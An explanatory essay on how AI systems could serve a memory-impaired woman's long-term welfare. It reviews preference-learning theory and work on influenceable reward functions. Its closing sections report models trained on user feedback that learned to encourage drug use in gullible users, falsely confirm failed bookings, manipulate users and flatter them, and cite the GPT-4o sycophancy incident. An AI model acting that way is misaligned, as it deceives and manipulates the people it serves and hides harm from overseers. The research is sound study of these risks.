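- Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, altered the feeds of people on Facebook, X and Reddit for six months, in an experiment with 9,386 users. Five alternative rankings, taken together, slightly reduced hostility between political camps but had no detectable effect on well-being, and users reported more negative experiences. These rankings followed researchers' ideas of good content, so the experiment did not test what would happen if people got what they asked for.

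Asking about every item would be exhausting, so designers look for answers that cover many cases. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) turns a survey of a person's values into weights for re-ranking her feed. *Compass* (2026), tested with 15 people, lets users add "See More" and "Avoid" preferences, with examples, as they go. Ruth could tell such a system that she wants no more slippers but still wants to hear about jigsaws.

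People also give answers that make them look good, and Ruth may say what her daughter would like to hear. To reduce this problem, Kim and colleagues had participants design a feed for an invented person instead of themselves. Ruth's answer at breakfast about what she would do at midnight is also partly a guess, and it may not match what she does. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024), which reviews ways to learn people's attitudes to risk, concludes that hypothetical choices do not predict actual ones.

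### What she says afterwards

The system could instead wait until the slippers have arrived and ask whether she is glad she bought them. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose such follow-ups for language models that give personal advice. Days or weeks after a conversation, users who opted in would report outcomes such as regret and progress towards their goals. By then a person knows things she could not have known when she chose, such as whether the slippers fit.

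Ruth's answer depends on when the system asks her. She may be delighted on the day the slippers arrive and sorry at the end of the month, when the heating is off. But if the system asks only about the slippers, she won't think of the heating unless somebody has connected the two for her. She also can't compare the evening she had with the one she would have had with the television off.

When someone has memory loss, what they say later about a choice is especially weak evidence of whether it was good for them. Ruth cannot regret an order she has forgotten, and if she misremembers disappointing parcels as good ones, she will sincerely approve of them. The system could also cause her approval by praising the slippers all week before asking what she thinks of them.

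### A rule for choices that conflict

Ruth orders on 80% of nights and holds back on the others, so her choices conflict with one another. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, offer a way to judge welfare from such a record. Roughly, they count $x$ as better for a person than $y$, written $x\,P^*\,y$, if and only if she never chooses $y$ when $x$ is available.

This relation cannot be circular if she always chooses something. Suppose it ranked slippers above a kettle, the kettle above a lamp, and the lamp above the slippers. If the channel offered all three, she could choose none of them, because each would rank below another that was available.

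The rule is attractive because it requires no theory of what Ruth really wants. *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, which defends the rule, points out that such theories may rest on assumptions nobody can verify. But the rule often gives no answer. Since Ruth sometimes buys and sometimes doesn't, it ranks neither option above the other. It does settle smaller matters. If she never buys the £30 slippers when the same pair is available for £20, the system can safely point out the cheaper price. Bernheim and Rangel report that, under weak assumptions, no other criterion draws more distinctions without overruling some of the person's choices. If so, no method that respects every choice Ruth makes can determine whether she should be shopping.

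To get further, an economist has to exclude some of the choices. Suppose Ruth also watches the channel in the afternoon and never orders anything then. If the economist drops the midnight choices, the rule implies she is better off not buying. If he drops the afternoon ones instead, the record is still mixed. Leaving out the midnight choices may be sensible, but he can't tell from the choices alone which to leave out. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about excluding choices that people make under conditions such as addiction.

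### What she wants to want, and what she would want

Ruth might also say that she wishes she did not feel drawn to the channel. This is a higher-order preference, meaning a desire about her own desires. The system can ask her about it directly or infer it from precautions she takes, such as handing the remote control to the neighbour. Knowing this preference helps the system distinguish a craving she would be glad to lose from a pleasure she stands by.

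But a higher-order preference can be mistaken too. Edelman and colleagues observe that someone's choice to put career before relationships looks the same whether it comes from her own ambition or from social pressure. Ruth's wish to be rid of the habit could come from her daughter's disapproval. Or she may have grown up believing that any spending on herself was shameful. In that case, fulfilling her wish would make her evenings less enjoyable for no good reason.

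Idealised preferences are what a person would want if she were informed and clear-headed, and most defenders of the desire account appeal to them. A system can approximate them by supplying the facts. On a morning when Ruth is alert, it could show her the cupboard, the bank statement and the heating bill, give her time, and ask what she would like to do. This corrects for forgetting, and her answer is still her own. A more ambitious approach is to have a model predict what she would say after far more information and reflection than she will ever have.

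That prediction is hard to check. Someone also has to decide what counts as full information, and Edelman and colleagues argue that the idea of preference cannot settle this, so the answer comes from outside judgements about a good life. Ruth's case is particularly difficult because she would have different needs if her memory were perfect. For example, she wouldn't need a label on the cupboard saying what is inside. The usual fix is to ask what a clear-headed Ruth would want for the Ruth who forgets, but that makes the clear-headed Ruth more like an adviser, whom the system has to imagine.

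Edelman and colleagues would rather record the reasons behind what people want. A ranking that puts ordering above not ordering leaves those reasons out. If Ruth orders slippers because she enjoys talking to the woman who takes the order, an evening call with a friend might serve her as well, but no ranking of slippers would reveal this. The researchers call representations that include such reasons "thick models of value" and acknowledge that these are still mostly theoretical.

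### How her life is going

A system could ask about her life instead of her purchases. Psychologists have several standard questionnaires for this. On the Satisfaction with Life Scale, a person rates from 1 to 7 how much she agrees with five statements about whether her life is close to what she wants. The PERMA Profiler covers positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment. Her answers would reflect the effects of the cold house and the empty bank account even if no one had traced either to the slippers.

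They are also noisy. Suppose Ruth fills in the life-satisfaction scale every week, that her total varies with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 4 points for reasons unrelated to shopping, and that giving up the channel would raise it by $\delta$ = 1 point. These numbers are invented. To have a good chance (80%) of detecting the change by the usual statistical standard, the system needs about this many independent readings with the channel, and as many again without it:

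$$n \approx \frac{16\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2} = \frac{16 \times 4^2}{1^2} = 256$$

That adds up to nearly ten years of questionnaires. A company could get an answer in weeks by pooling data from thousands of customers, but it would learn only how shopping channels affect people on average, and they may affect Ruth differently.

The choice of questionnaire also favours some accounts of welfare over others. Her life-satisfaction score may rise because the evening calls cheer her, while her score on a scale that includes managing one's own surroundings may fall as the cupboard fills. Bernheim argues that measuring well-being directly and inferring it from choices both face "serious conceptual difficulties".

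Here is one way the evidence about Ruth's shopping might turn out:

| Evidence | What the system finds | What it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Her orders | She buys on 80% of nights | Leaving things alone |
| Her answer at breakfast | She has enough slippers | Discouraging orders |
| Her answer a week later | She likes the parcels she remembers | Leaving things alone |
| Bernheim and Rangel's rule | Her choices are mixed | No verdict, except on price |
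| What she wants to want | She would like to lose the craving | Helping her resist |
| Her answer with the bills in front of her | One small order a month, and the heating on | A budget |
| Life satisfaction | Higher in weeks with long calls to the order line | Keeping the company |

Most of these findings fit with keeping the conversation and cutting the spending. A system that used only the orders, or only the answer at breakfast, would have no reason to consider that option.

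### "Machine Love"

*Machine Love* (Lehman, 2023) explores how a machine might serve a person's growth instead of her engagement. Lehman treats love as a practical skill that requires no feelings, real or simulated. Its four parts come from the psychoanalyst Erich Fromm: care for her growth, readiness to respond to her, respect for her own aims, and deepening knowledge of her.

Lehman's experiments take place in a small grid, which a simulated person explores for squares that satisfy five kinds of need, from food and shelter up to creative work. She always attends to the lowest unmet need. Lehman added squares that were very attractive but satisfied the need for belonging only slowly, as a stand-in for addictive social media. She spent much longer on them, which left less time for her higher needs. He then let an optimiser redesign the grid to maximise engagement. Engagement and flourishing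 rose together at first, but flourishing later fell as the grid filled with these squares. The outcome follows from how he built the grid, as he more or less says himself, but it is still a useful warning that a product can improve people's lives in its first months and harm them later under the same objective.

Nobody can observe a person's flourishing directly in real life, so Lehman next had an OpenAI language model estimate it from a log of her activities. From entries such as 280 minutes of browsing social media between work and meals, the model judged, from the perspective of a thoughtful friend, that she was not growing. It wrongly made the same judgement about simulated people who had found a supportive creative community online. When Lehman let the system have a short conversation with each person about how the browsing felt, it consistently told the two groups apart. A log of Ruth's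 evenings would look just as bleak, but asking her about them might reveal that she and the woman on the order line have been comparing gardens for months.

A third test concerned patterns that a person may not see in herself. The system read simulated diaries about a relationship and inferred whether each partner was anxious, avoidant or secure. It did well when the partners' styles matched or were classically mismatched, but when an insecure person had a secure partner, it usually judged both to be secure.

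No humans took part. Language models also played the users in the conversations and wrote their diaries, so the simulated users described their experiences as their prompts directed. Ruth, however, might be too proud to mention that she is lonely, or she might not have noticed.

Lehman himself warns that a measure of love could stop tracking actual love if a system optimised heavily for it, as happened with engagement. He also warns that a caring system could become overbearing, and that a machine that understands psychology is better equipped to manipulate. His suggested safeguards include regular checks with the user, a right to opt out, and several independent conceptions of loving action running at once. The system would act where they agreed and avoid anything deeply harmful under even one of them. In the case of Ruth's shopping, that would probably rule out both cutting off her phone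 calls and letting her run out of money for heating.

### Training for the long run

Anderson and colleagues want companies to offer at least one widely available mode that they train and test for long-term well-being rather than for approval of the next reply. Users would opt in and choose a role for the model: a concierge that does as they ask, a collaborator that thinks with them, or a coach that challenges them. Of the three proposed sources of training signal, the one that needs the fewest resources scores single replies for features that psychologists associate with well-being, such as helping someone tolerate uncertainty. The one that needs the most compares whole conversations by how people later felt about the outcome, and favors those that led to less regret.

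In between is a model that predicts the eventual outcome from a conversation that is still going on. If $\Phi(s)$ is the predicted final score in situation $s$, the system can receive part of its reward early:

$$r'_t = r_t + \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

With $\gamma$ at 1, if a talk raises Ruth's predicted life-satisfaction score from 24 to 24.5, the system earns half a point that night instead of waiting three months for a questionnaire. If $\Phi$ is zero at the end, the added terms cancel over the whole period except for the starting prediction, which the system cannot change. So the best policy stays the same, and the system can learn it faster. Anderson and colleagues note that this technique helps assign credit but does not help specify the goal. If the questionnaire leaves out something that matters to Ruth, the system will learn to neglect it sooner.

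Laukkonen and colleagues argue more broadly that training a model only to avoid harms leads to fixing faults one at a time, sometimes after they have hurt somebody, and leaves a large range of behaviour that is merely "not-unsafe". They would make flourishing a technical target throughout development, from selecting training data to the final tests. They compare this to when psychology, after decades of studying illness, began to study what makes lives go well.

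Both proposals face the objection that outcomes measured weeks later are too noisy to train on. Anderson and colleagues agree that measurement is difficult. They would first use follow-ups to evaluate models, and would train on them only where the measures had proved valid. They add that companies already optimise for engagement and retention, and that nobody audits how this affects people in the long run. This is a good argument for measuring well-being across many users. The ten years of questionnaires suggest that it is a weaker argument for a system that has to learn what suits one woman.

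Measuring people's lives can also become surveillance. The reply is that follow-ups should be optional, minimal and designed to protect privacy. A chatbot company can meet those conditions with a short survey. But a caretaking system already tracks when Ruth takes her pills and goes out, and a designer who finds her answers unreliable will be tempted to replace them with more sensors.

The remaining objection is that someone else's values will decide what counts as well-being. Laukkonen and colleagues answer that individuals and communities should choose the goals, with many centres of oversight instead of one. Anderson and colleagues rely on the user's right to choose a role, to see a brief reason whenever the model disagrees with her, and to override it. They admit that defaults and labels can still steer people. Overriding is also a problem in Ruth's case, because she might choose the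 coach in the morning and switch to the concierge at midnight, when the last pair of slippers is about to sell. The provider could protect the morning's choice by delaying the switch for a day, but then she could not overrule the system when she wanted to.

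## What if the system can change what she wants?

Delaying Ruth's switch from coach to concierge settles which of her conflicting wants the system obeys. But a system that talks with her every day also affects what she will want next month. If its goal is to satisfy her, it can do so by changing what she wants.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) begins with a similar case. Alice has health problems, so she asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that request and order fast food. The assistant has to overrule either what she planned earlier or what she wants now.

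Suppose the assistant's developers trained it to maximise Alice's future satisfaction. During training it learned that soothing her worries about her health leaves her more satisfied than urging her to eat vegetables. So it soothes her, and she keeps eating badly but no longer feels guilty. She ends up sincerely approving of what it did, though it would have horrified her when she first asked for help.

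### A reward function that moves

In ordinary reinforcement learning, actions change the situation while the reward function stays fixed. Carroll and colleagues add a second moving part, $\theta$, for the person's state of mind. It includes anything that affects how she judges things, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each action can now change both, with probabilities

$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

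and each state of mind has its own reward function $R_\theta$. The same evening can score well under one and badly under another, so a designer has to decide which version of the person scores each moment. Often no policy is best according to every version she could become.

Carroll and colleagues argue that treating $\theta$ as part of the situation, and keeping a single reward function that depends on it, doesn't settle the question. The natural way to do this is to let the person score each moment as she is at that moment, which is already one of the disputed answers. They call it real-time reward, and it sounds reasonable because she is the one living through the moment.

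In their example of what goes wrong, a system chooses at each step whether to show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing him the theories turns him into a conspiracy theorist or keeps him one, while doing nothing returns him to his natural state.

| Who is judging | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob in his natural state | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

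Bob starts in his natural state, so the first dose of conspiracy theories scores −100. By the next step he has changed, and every further dose scores 100.

| Number of steps | Total for always doing nothing | Total for always showing them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

From three steps onwards, the system does best by converting him. His original objection counts against this only once, at the start. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning to maximise clicks have roughly this objective, because each click reflects what the person wants at that moment.

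Someone who trusts these numbers could answer that Bob is better off converted. But the totals are meaningful only if welfare adds up over time and both versions of Bob use the same scale. Philosophers dispute both assumptions, and the argument over the heroin model also ended in a disagreement about scales. Another answer is that Bob's first objection should have been larger, given how long the conversion would last. But the converted Bob could then raise his own numbers for the same reason, and the two could keep raising them indefinitely.

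### Holding her to what she first wanted

Scoring the system by the wants a person had at the start may stop it from changing her wants to suit itself, but it can also keep her from changing them herself. It protects Bob if he starts out in his natural state. If he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the system keeps supplying him with conspiracy theories, and if he drifts away from them, it draws him back in, whatever he now wants. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. They also imagine a therapy chatbot that learns its goal from a man who currently endorses his own unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot would keep encouraging those patterns, even if he was bound to question them later.

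Periodically relearning the reward function may not help, because someone who is locked in will ask for more of the same. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) models a milder form of lock-in across a whole society. Each simulated person has an assistant that keeps a record of her values. At each step, the record moves a fraction $\lambda$ of the way towards her current values, while the assistant's influence moves her a fraction $\alpha$ of the way back towards the record. Experience also pulls her towards values that suit her circumstances.

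If those circumstances drift at a steady rate, and we ignore friends and chance, these rules imply that she trails them by $1 + \alpha/\lambda$ times as much as she would without an assistant. With $\alpha$ at 0.2 and $\lambda$ at 0.1, she trails three times as far behind. A system with a record of how much Ruth loves giving Sunday lunch might keep arranging lunches after they have begun to exhaust her, and its encouragement might lead her to continue. The model also contains what Tomašev and colleagues call trust traps. People use the assistant more when its record matches their values, so the record and the values can match perfectly while both lag behind the person's circumstances. The strength of the assistant's pull is an assumption, and nobody has measured it for someone like Ruth.

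Scoring by her original wants can even give the system an incentive to change them. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but his assistant could motivate him to. Once he lives as a poet he hates it, and scores each step at −10. Judged by his original ambition, the best policy is still to get him writing and keep him writing. This objective ignores any change in what he wants, but pursuing it causes one, because living as a poet makes him hate it. The objective also sets no limit on how unhappy he could become. Ruth may always have wanted to stay in her own house whatever happened, and a system that served only that wish could keep her there for years while she spent her evenings frightened.

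### How far ahead the system looks

To say that a system influenced someone, we need to know what would have happened otherwise. Carroll and colleagues compare how a person's wants develop with how they would have developed if the system had done nothing. An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that is best under it makes her wants develop differently from that baseline. This includes side effects, such as Ruth losing her wish to go out after a winter behind a locked door, even if the system has no representation of her wants.

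The totals for Bob suggest an easy safeguard, letting the system plan only a step or two ahead. Some kinds of influence take time, and a system trained on single evenings cannot discover one that takes a month. Influence also tends to reduce reward at first, so it raises the total only if enough steps remain afterwards. Carroll and colleagues prove a version of this for simple cases with two possible reward functions and a change that cannot be undone. If some policy gets more reward per step on average after the change than any policy gets without it, maximising real-time reward will favour the change once the horizon is long enough.

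But a short horizon also creates bad incentives. Clickbait gets a click now but loses the reader's trust later, so a system that optimizes only for the next step will choose it. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to get rid of clickbait. Similarly, telling Ruth that her daughter is coming tomorrow may calm her tonight, but a system that optimizes only for tonight will ignore her disappointment when her daughter doesn't come.

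The right length is also hard to find by trial and error. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, leaving the person alone earns 1 point per step. Influencing him loses 10 points in each of the first two steps, then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, until the rewards turn negative.

| Horizon in steps | Leave him alone | Influence him |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 6 | 6 | 10 |
| 15 | 15 | 19 |
| 16 | 16 | 15 |

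Influencing her scores better than not influencing her at every horizon from 6 to 15 steps, and worse at all others. A designer who tested the system only at 5 and 16 steps would find nothing wrong. Carroll and colleagues also construct a contrived case in which the better choice alternates between odd and even horizons forever.

Ruth's system can't easily avoid this problem by focusing on the short term, because its purpose is her long-term welfare. If it gives later rewards enough weight to account for a harm three months away, a three-month effort to change her may also become worthwhile.

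### Whose judgement should count?

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, which differ mainly in which version of the person scores the outcome. The table shows how optimizing each one would affect Bob, starting in his natural state, and Derek. Where several policies tie for best under an objective, the table lists the least desirable one, as Carroll and colleagues do.

| Objective | Who scores each moment | Bob | Derek |
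|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at that moment | Converts him | Leaves him alone |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Converts him | Pushes him into poetry until the last step |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as he would have been by then without the system | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry |
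| Constrained real-time reward | The person at that moment, but his wants must develop as they would without the system | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
| Myopic reward | The person at that moment, with no thought for later moments | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry |
| Privileged reward | One version that the designer picks | Depends on the pick | Depends on the pick |
| ParetoUD | Every version he could become | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |

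The case for final reward is that people learn, and judge better in hindsight. Its weakness is that the system can influence the person who judges it. A system maximizing final reward would convert Bob even if it had only one step, because the converted Bob gives 100 to the action that converted him. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings resembles this objective, because people rate a response after reading it, and flattery can improve the rating. A system could influence Ruth's verdict on the slippers a week later in the same way.

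The natural shifts reward lets a person grow in her own way, which avoids the crudest lock-in. But it rules out helping her develop better than she would have alone, and it still pushes Derek into poetry because his natural self longs for it. For Ruth, the natural course also includes losing more of her memory.

Constrained real-time reward permits only policies under which her wants develop exactly as they would have without the system. Of these, the best one is the one she enjoys most. This leaves very little for a companion to do, and in most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, the only optimal policy is to do nothing.

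Myopic reward takes the short horizon to its limit, so it keeps the clickbait problem and loses useful planning. It also wouldn't help Bob return to his earlier views if he is already a conspiracy theorist. Privileged reward works well if the designer picks the right version of the person, such as Ruth when she is informed and clear-headed. Evans and colleagues' attempt to infer what someone would want without temptation is an example of this approach. But someone has to choose that version for her, and Derek's case shows that serving even a single fixed set of wants can change the person who has them.

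The last objective is the most cautious. Carroll and colleagues call a policy $\pi$ unambiguously desirable if every version of the person that the system could bring about likes it at least as much as inaction:

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every reachable } \theta$$

Here $EU_\theta$ is the total that version $\theta$ expects to give, and $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, ParetoUD chooses one that cannot be improved for one version without making it worse for another. So it allows influence only where every possible version of her judges that it leaves her no worse off. Each of the other seven objectives can fail this test.

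The difficulty is that every possible self has a veto. Bob's natural self vetoes the conspiracy theories, and the unhappy poet vetoes the encouragement to write. Over several years of memory loss, Ruth might come to believe that her pills are poison. If that state of mind is reachable, the Ruth who holds it can veto a reminder to take them today, even if she never reaches it. Inaction always passes the test and is often the only option that does. Carroll and colleagues suggest that when this happens, designers should ask whether to build the system at all.

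Unanimity can also permit something unpleasant. In another of their examples, a man drinks one unit of water a day, wants to drink two, and always drinks one less than he aims for. The system can make him anxious about dehydration until he aims for three and so drinks two. ParetoUD allows this, though Carroll and colleagues find the case hard to judge. The rule tests only whether more water is better by the standards of each version of him, so it doesn't count the harm of making him more anxious. The researchers acknowledge that their formalism has no explicit way to express preferences about being influenced.

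### The same numbers with a different story

Diana is tired and scrolling through her phone on the couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out or leave her alone. While tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once energised, she scores a nudge at 100 and thinks the trainer should nudge her even when she is tired.

Diana's numbers are exactly the same as Bob's. Many people who would want the system to leave Bob alone would be glad for it to nudge Diana, but an objective that uses only the numbers has to treat them alike. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the mathematical structure may not contain enough information to determine the right behaviour.

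One could object that the model leaves out something relevant, perhaps that Diana signed up for the trainer and Bob never asked for any of this. Carroll and colleagues accept that the argument depends partly on an incomplete description, but doubt that anyone could supply everything relevant in practice. Their doubt seems right for a system that handles every kind of request. A caretaking system has a narrower job, and recording that Ruth once said "Talk me out of it if it's icy" would at least distinguish some of its cases. The numbers also don't determine which kinds of influence are acceptable even with her agreement, which is a question about manipulation.

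### Putting a limit on influence

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, start from the view that systems like these will influence people whatever designers do. They object that ParetoUD would probably recommend inaction in most real situations. Instead, they would have the system pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being within five constraints:

- Her immediate wants, practical goals, commitments and values should not come into lasting conflict.
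- She should not regret the outcome when she looks back at the end.
- The system may change her preferences only by a limited amount.
- Her factual errors should not grow, where they affect what she wants.
- When the system is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

The limit on influence is the most developed response to Bob's problem. It compares what the person is expected to want under the system's policy $\pi$ with what she would want under a baseline policy $\pi_0$:

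$$\Delta(t) = d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big), \qquad \sum_t \Delta(t) \le B, \qquad \Delta(t) \le \delta_{\max}$$

Here $d$ is a measure of distance, $B$ is a total budget for influence, and $\delta_{\max}$ is a cap at each step.

Suppose Ruth would want to go for a walk on 60% of evenings without the system, and the system's talk about cosy nights in brings this down to 55% in the first week and holds it there. The gap is 5 percentage points every week. A cap of 5 points would allow the whole change in the first week. Kanwal and Tran describe the cap as a limit on speed, but the formula limits the size of the gap. To limit speed, it would have to compare each week's gap with the previous week's.

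The budget has a different fault, which is that it counts the same 5-point change again each week. A budget of 100 therefore runs out after twenty weeks, even though her wants changed only in the first. Over a long enough period, any fixed budget rules out every lasting change, including one Ruth would welcome, such as coming to enjoy a morning walk with the neighbour. Both faults look fixable, and Kanwal and Tran present the formulas as a sketch.

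Two of the other constraints also need changes to suit Ruth. The regret constraint relies on her final state of mind, so it has the same weakness as final reward unless the limit on influence is tight. The factual-error constraint would rule out the storm story, but it compares her beliefs tomorrow with her beliefs today, so an honest system would violate it whenever she forgot something that mattered to her choices. It would be fairer to compare her beliefs with those she would have had without the system.

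The choice of baseline is the deeper problem. If Ruth's craving for the shopping channel would grow without help, then letting it grow counts as zero influence, while helping her resist it uses up the budget. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a no-intervention baseline is suitable for limiting manipulation but insufficient where a person's existing path already contains harm, such as addiction. In such cases, they say, preserving the person's agency may require intervention. They allow other baselines, such as a human tutor for an educational system. For Ruth that might be a good human carer, but most of the difficulty would then be in deciding what a good carer would do about the shopping.

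### How steady are people's wants without any help?

All these limits require the system to tell its own effect on a person from changes that would have happened anyway. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) shows how unsteady considered judgements can be even when nobody is trying to change them. Participants read about pairs of hypothetical kidney patients and chose who should get the only available kidney. The analysis covers 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Each session contained 60 choices, and six of the pairs came up twice in every session, with the details reordered so that people would not recognise them.

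On average, people changed their answer to a repeated pair 6–20% of the time, depending on the pair. They changed more often when the choice involved more trade-offs. Some of these reversals happened within a single session, so the figure includes both momentary wavering and change over days. Keswani and colleagues also fitted a simple model to each person's answers in each session. The models matched slightly less closely the further apart the sessions were.

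This instability matters when a machine learns from a person's choices. Neural networks trained on each person's own choices made more mistakes for the 153 people who were less steady in both their answers and their fitted models than for the 147 who were steadier in both. The gap was as large as 16 percentage points. For the less steady group, errors also generally grew as time passed after training.

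Some of the steadier participants came to rely more on whichever feature they considered most important. This may be because they had worked out what they really thought, in which case the system should follow their later answers, or just because they were tired, in which case the earlier answers are better. Keswani and colleagues say that choices alone can't show which explanation is right, and recommend asking people for their reasons. The participants were lay people judging imaginary patients over a few days, so the percentages don't apply to Ruth, but her answers could change for either of the same reasons, or because her memory is failing.

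It also makes the limit on influence hard to enforce. Suppose the system lowers the share of evenings on which Ruth wants a walk from 60% to 55%. By the formula used earlier for questionnaires, reliably detecting that change would take about 1,500 evenings with the system and 1,500 without it, or more than eight years in total.

### When the influence is a relationship

Bob's system influences him through a separate action that it could omit. A companion's influence is harder to isolate. In *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) use "socioaffective alignment" to describe how an AI system behaves within the social and psychological world it creates with its user, where her preferences change through the relationship itself. They argue that this mutual shaping becomes much stronger when she sees the system as a social partner. This depends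 on her perceiving a relationship, not on the system feeling anything.

Psychologists describe three marks of a close relationship: each side's behaviour affects the other, neither side is replaceable, and what happened before carries over into what happens next. Ruth could come to see all three in her relationship with a system that remembers her sister's name, adapts to her over months and handles her pills and phone calls. The resulting conflicts are within Ruth herself, such as between comfort now and welfare later, or between the ease of talking to the system and her wish to keep her human friends.

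"Doing nothing" is hard to define for a system that can change what Ruth wants. If a companion that has chatted with her every morning for a year stops talking, that will probably affect what she wants too. Carroll and colleagues accept that the inaction policy can be difficult to specify, and advise more caution where it is. Kirk and colleagues point out that much of the research on how people respond to computers comes from single sessions, whereas Ruth would live with her companion for years.

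## Do today's AI systems please people in ways that harm them?

Most studies of how chatbots affect people have followed working-age adults for a few minutes or a few weeks, so nobody has yet studied anyone quite like Ruth. Within those limits, there is good evidence that chatbots flatter people and that flattery changes how people judge themselves. The evidence on loneliness and dependence is weaker, and some of it favours companion chatbots.

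### Learning whom to flatter

In an early demonstration, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model whose makers had already trained it to behave safely. It talked with other language models playing users, which gave each conversation a thumbs up or a thumbs down. The researchers trained the model to make well-rated replies more likely, and repeated the cycle until ratings stopped rising.

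In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about a temptation, such as drugs, and rated it well if it encouraged them to give in. In another, users asked the model to book a flight, but the booking tool failed in a way they could not see. Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging drug use and claiming that failed bookings had succeeded.

A model can be expected to learn to do harm if every user rewards it, so the more important experiment made only 2% of the therapy users gullible and had the other 98% reward sound advice. A model that had to treat 100 such users alike would do best by giving them all sound advice, which would please 98. But if the conversation contains hints about which users are gullible, the model can please all 100 by treating the two groups differently. The trained model did this, behaving well with nearly everyone and encouraging the self-destructive plans of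 the few who would reward it for doing so. A system that has served Ruth for a year would have far better hints than a few lines about her character.

Williams and colleagues tried two defences. Mixing in ordinary safety training helped little, even when it made up three quarters of the data. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations before training worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, though, the model stopped lying about the ticket and instead talked users out of the trip, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather. This resembles the storm story and is harder to catch than a false confirmation. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no change in the harmful models.

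The researchers also had a trained model write out its reasoning before it replied, and it almost always justified the harmful reply as good for the user. Written reasoning may not reflect what produces a model's answer, so this does not establish a motive. But a manufacturer who checked the logs of Ruth's system for bad intentions might find only statements of concern for her welfare.

All the users were simulated, and the researchers designed some of them to reward harm. The conversations lasted one or two exchanges because training over longer ones was unstable. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn to find such users through training if they exist, but not how many there are or how well the method would work on them.

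On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and users found that it praised almost anything they wrote. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought this and other changes had together weakened the training signal that had been limiting sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery). The results of its usual tests had looked good, and early users seemed to like the update. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released it anyway.

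If the company's own account of the cause is right, ratings from real users can push a real product towards flattery, as the simulation suggested. The account contains no evidence that the model picked out vulnerable people. Anderson and colleagues add that users complained when the model was too affirming and again when a later one seemed cold, so a company that only follows complaints will not find the right balance either.

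### What flattering advice does

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested how flattery affects the person who receives it. Their preprint reported two experiments, and the version they published in *Science* (2026) under the same title added a third.

The researchers first measured how much chatbots flatter. They gave 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, thousands of requests for advice and descriptions of things people had done or planned to do. On average, the models endorsed the user's actions 49% more often than people did. The prompts included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models took the poster's side in 51% of them.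 The models also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful actions, including pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document.

For the experiments, Cheng and colleagues recruited Americans with an average age of 38 and randomly assigned each to receive flattering or critical advice about a conflict. The last two columns show how much the flattered group's average differed from the other group's, on scales from 1 to 7.

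| Participants | What they did | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 804 | Imagined a conflict and read one reply | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| 801 | The same, but some thought a person had written the reply | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| 800 | Discussed a real conflict of their own over eight turns | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effect was smallest with people's own conflicts, the case that matters most, but it was still large enough to worry about after one short chat. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received critical advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had been flattered.

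People also preferred the flattering responses, rating them 9–15% higher in quality and saying they were 13% more likely to come back with similar questions. Many described the flattering model as objective or fair. Neither a warm, human-sounding style nor knowing that an AI had written the advice changed how much it swayed people, although they trusted the advice less when they knew.

Suppose Ruth quarrels with her daughter over the bank balance and tells the system about it that evening. If the system takes her side, she will probably feel better, think well of the system, and be a little less inclined to ring her daughter in the morning. Any measure based on her satisfaction would rate the conversation highly.

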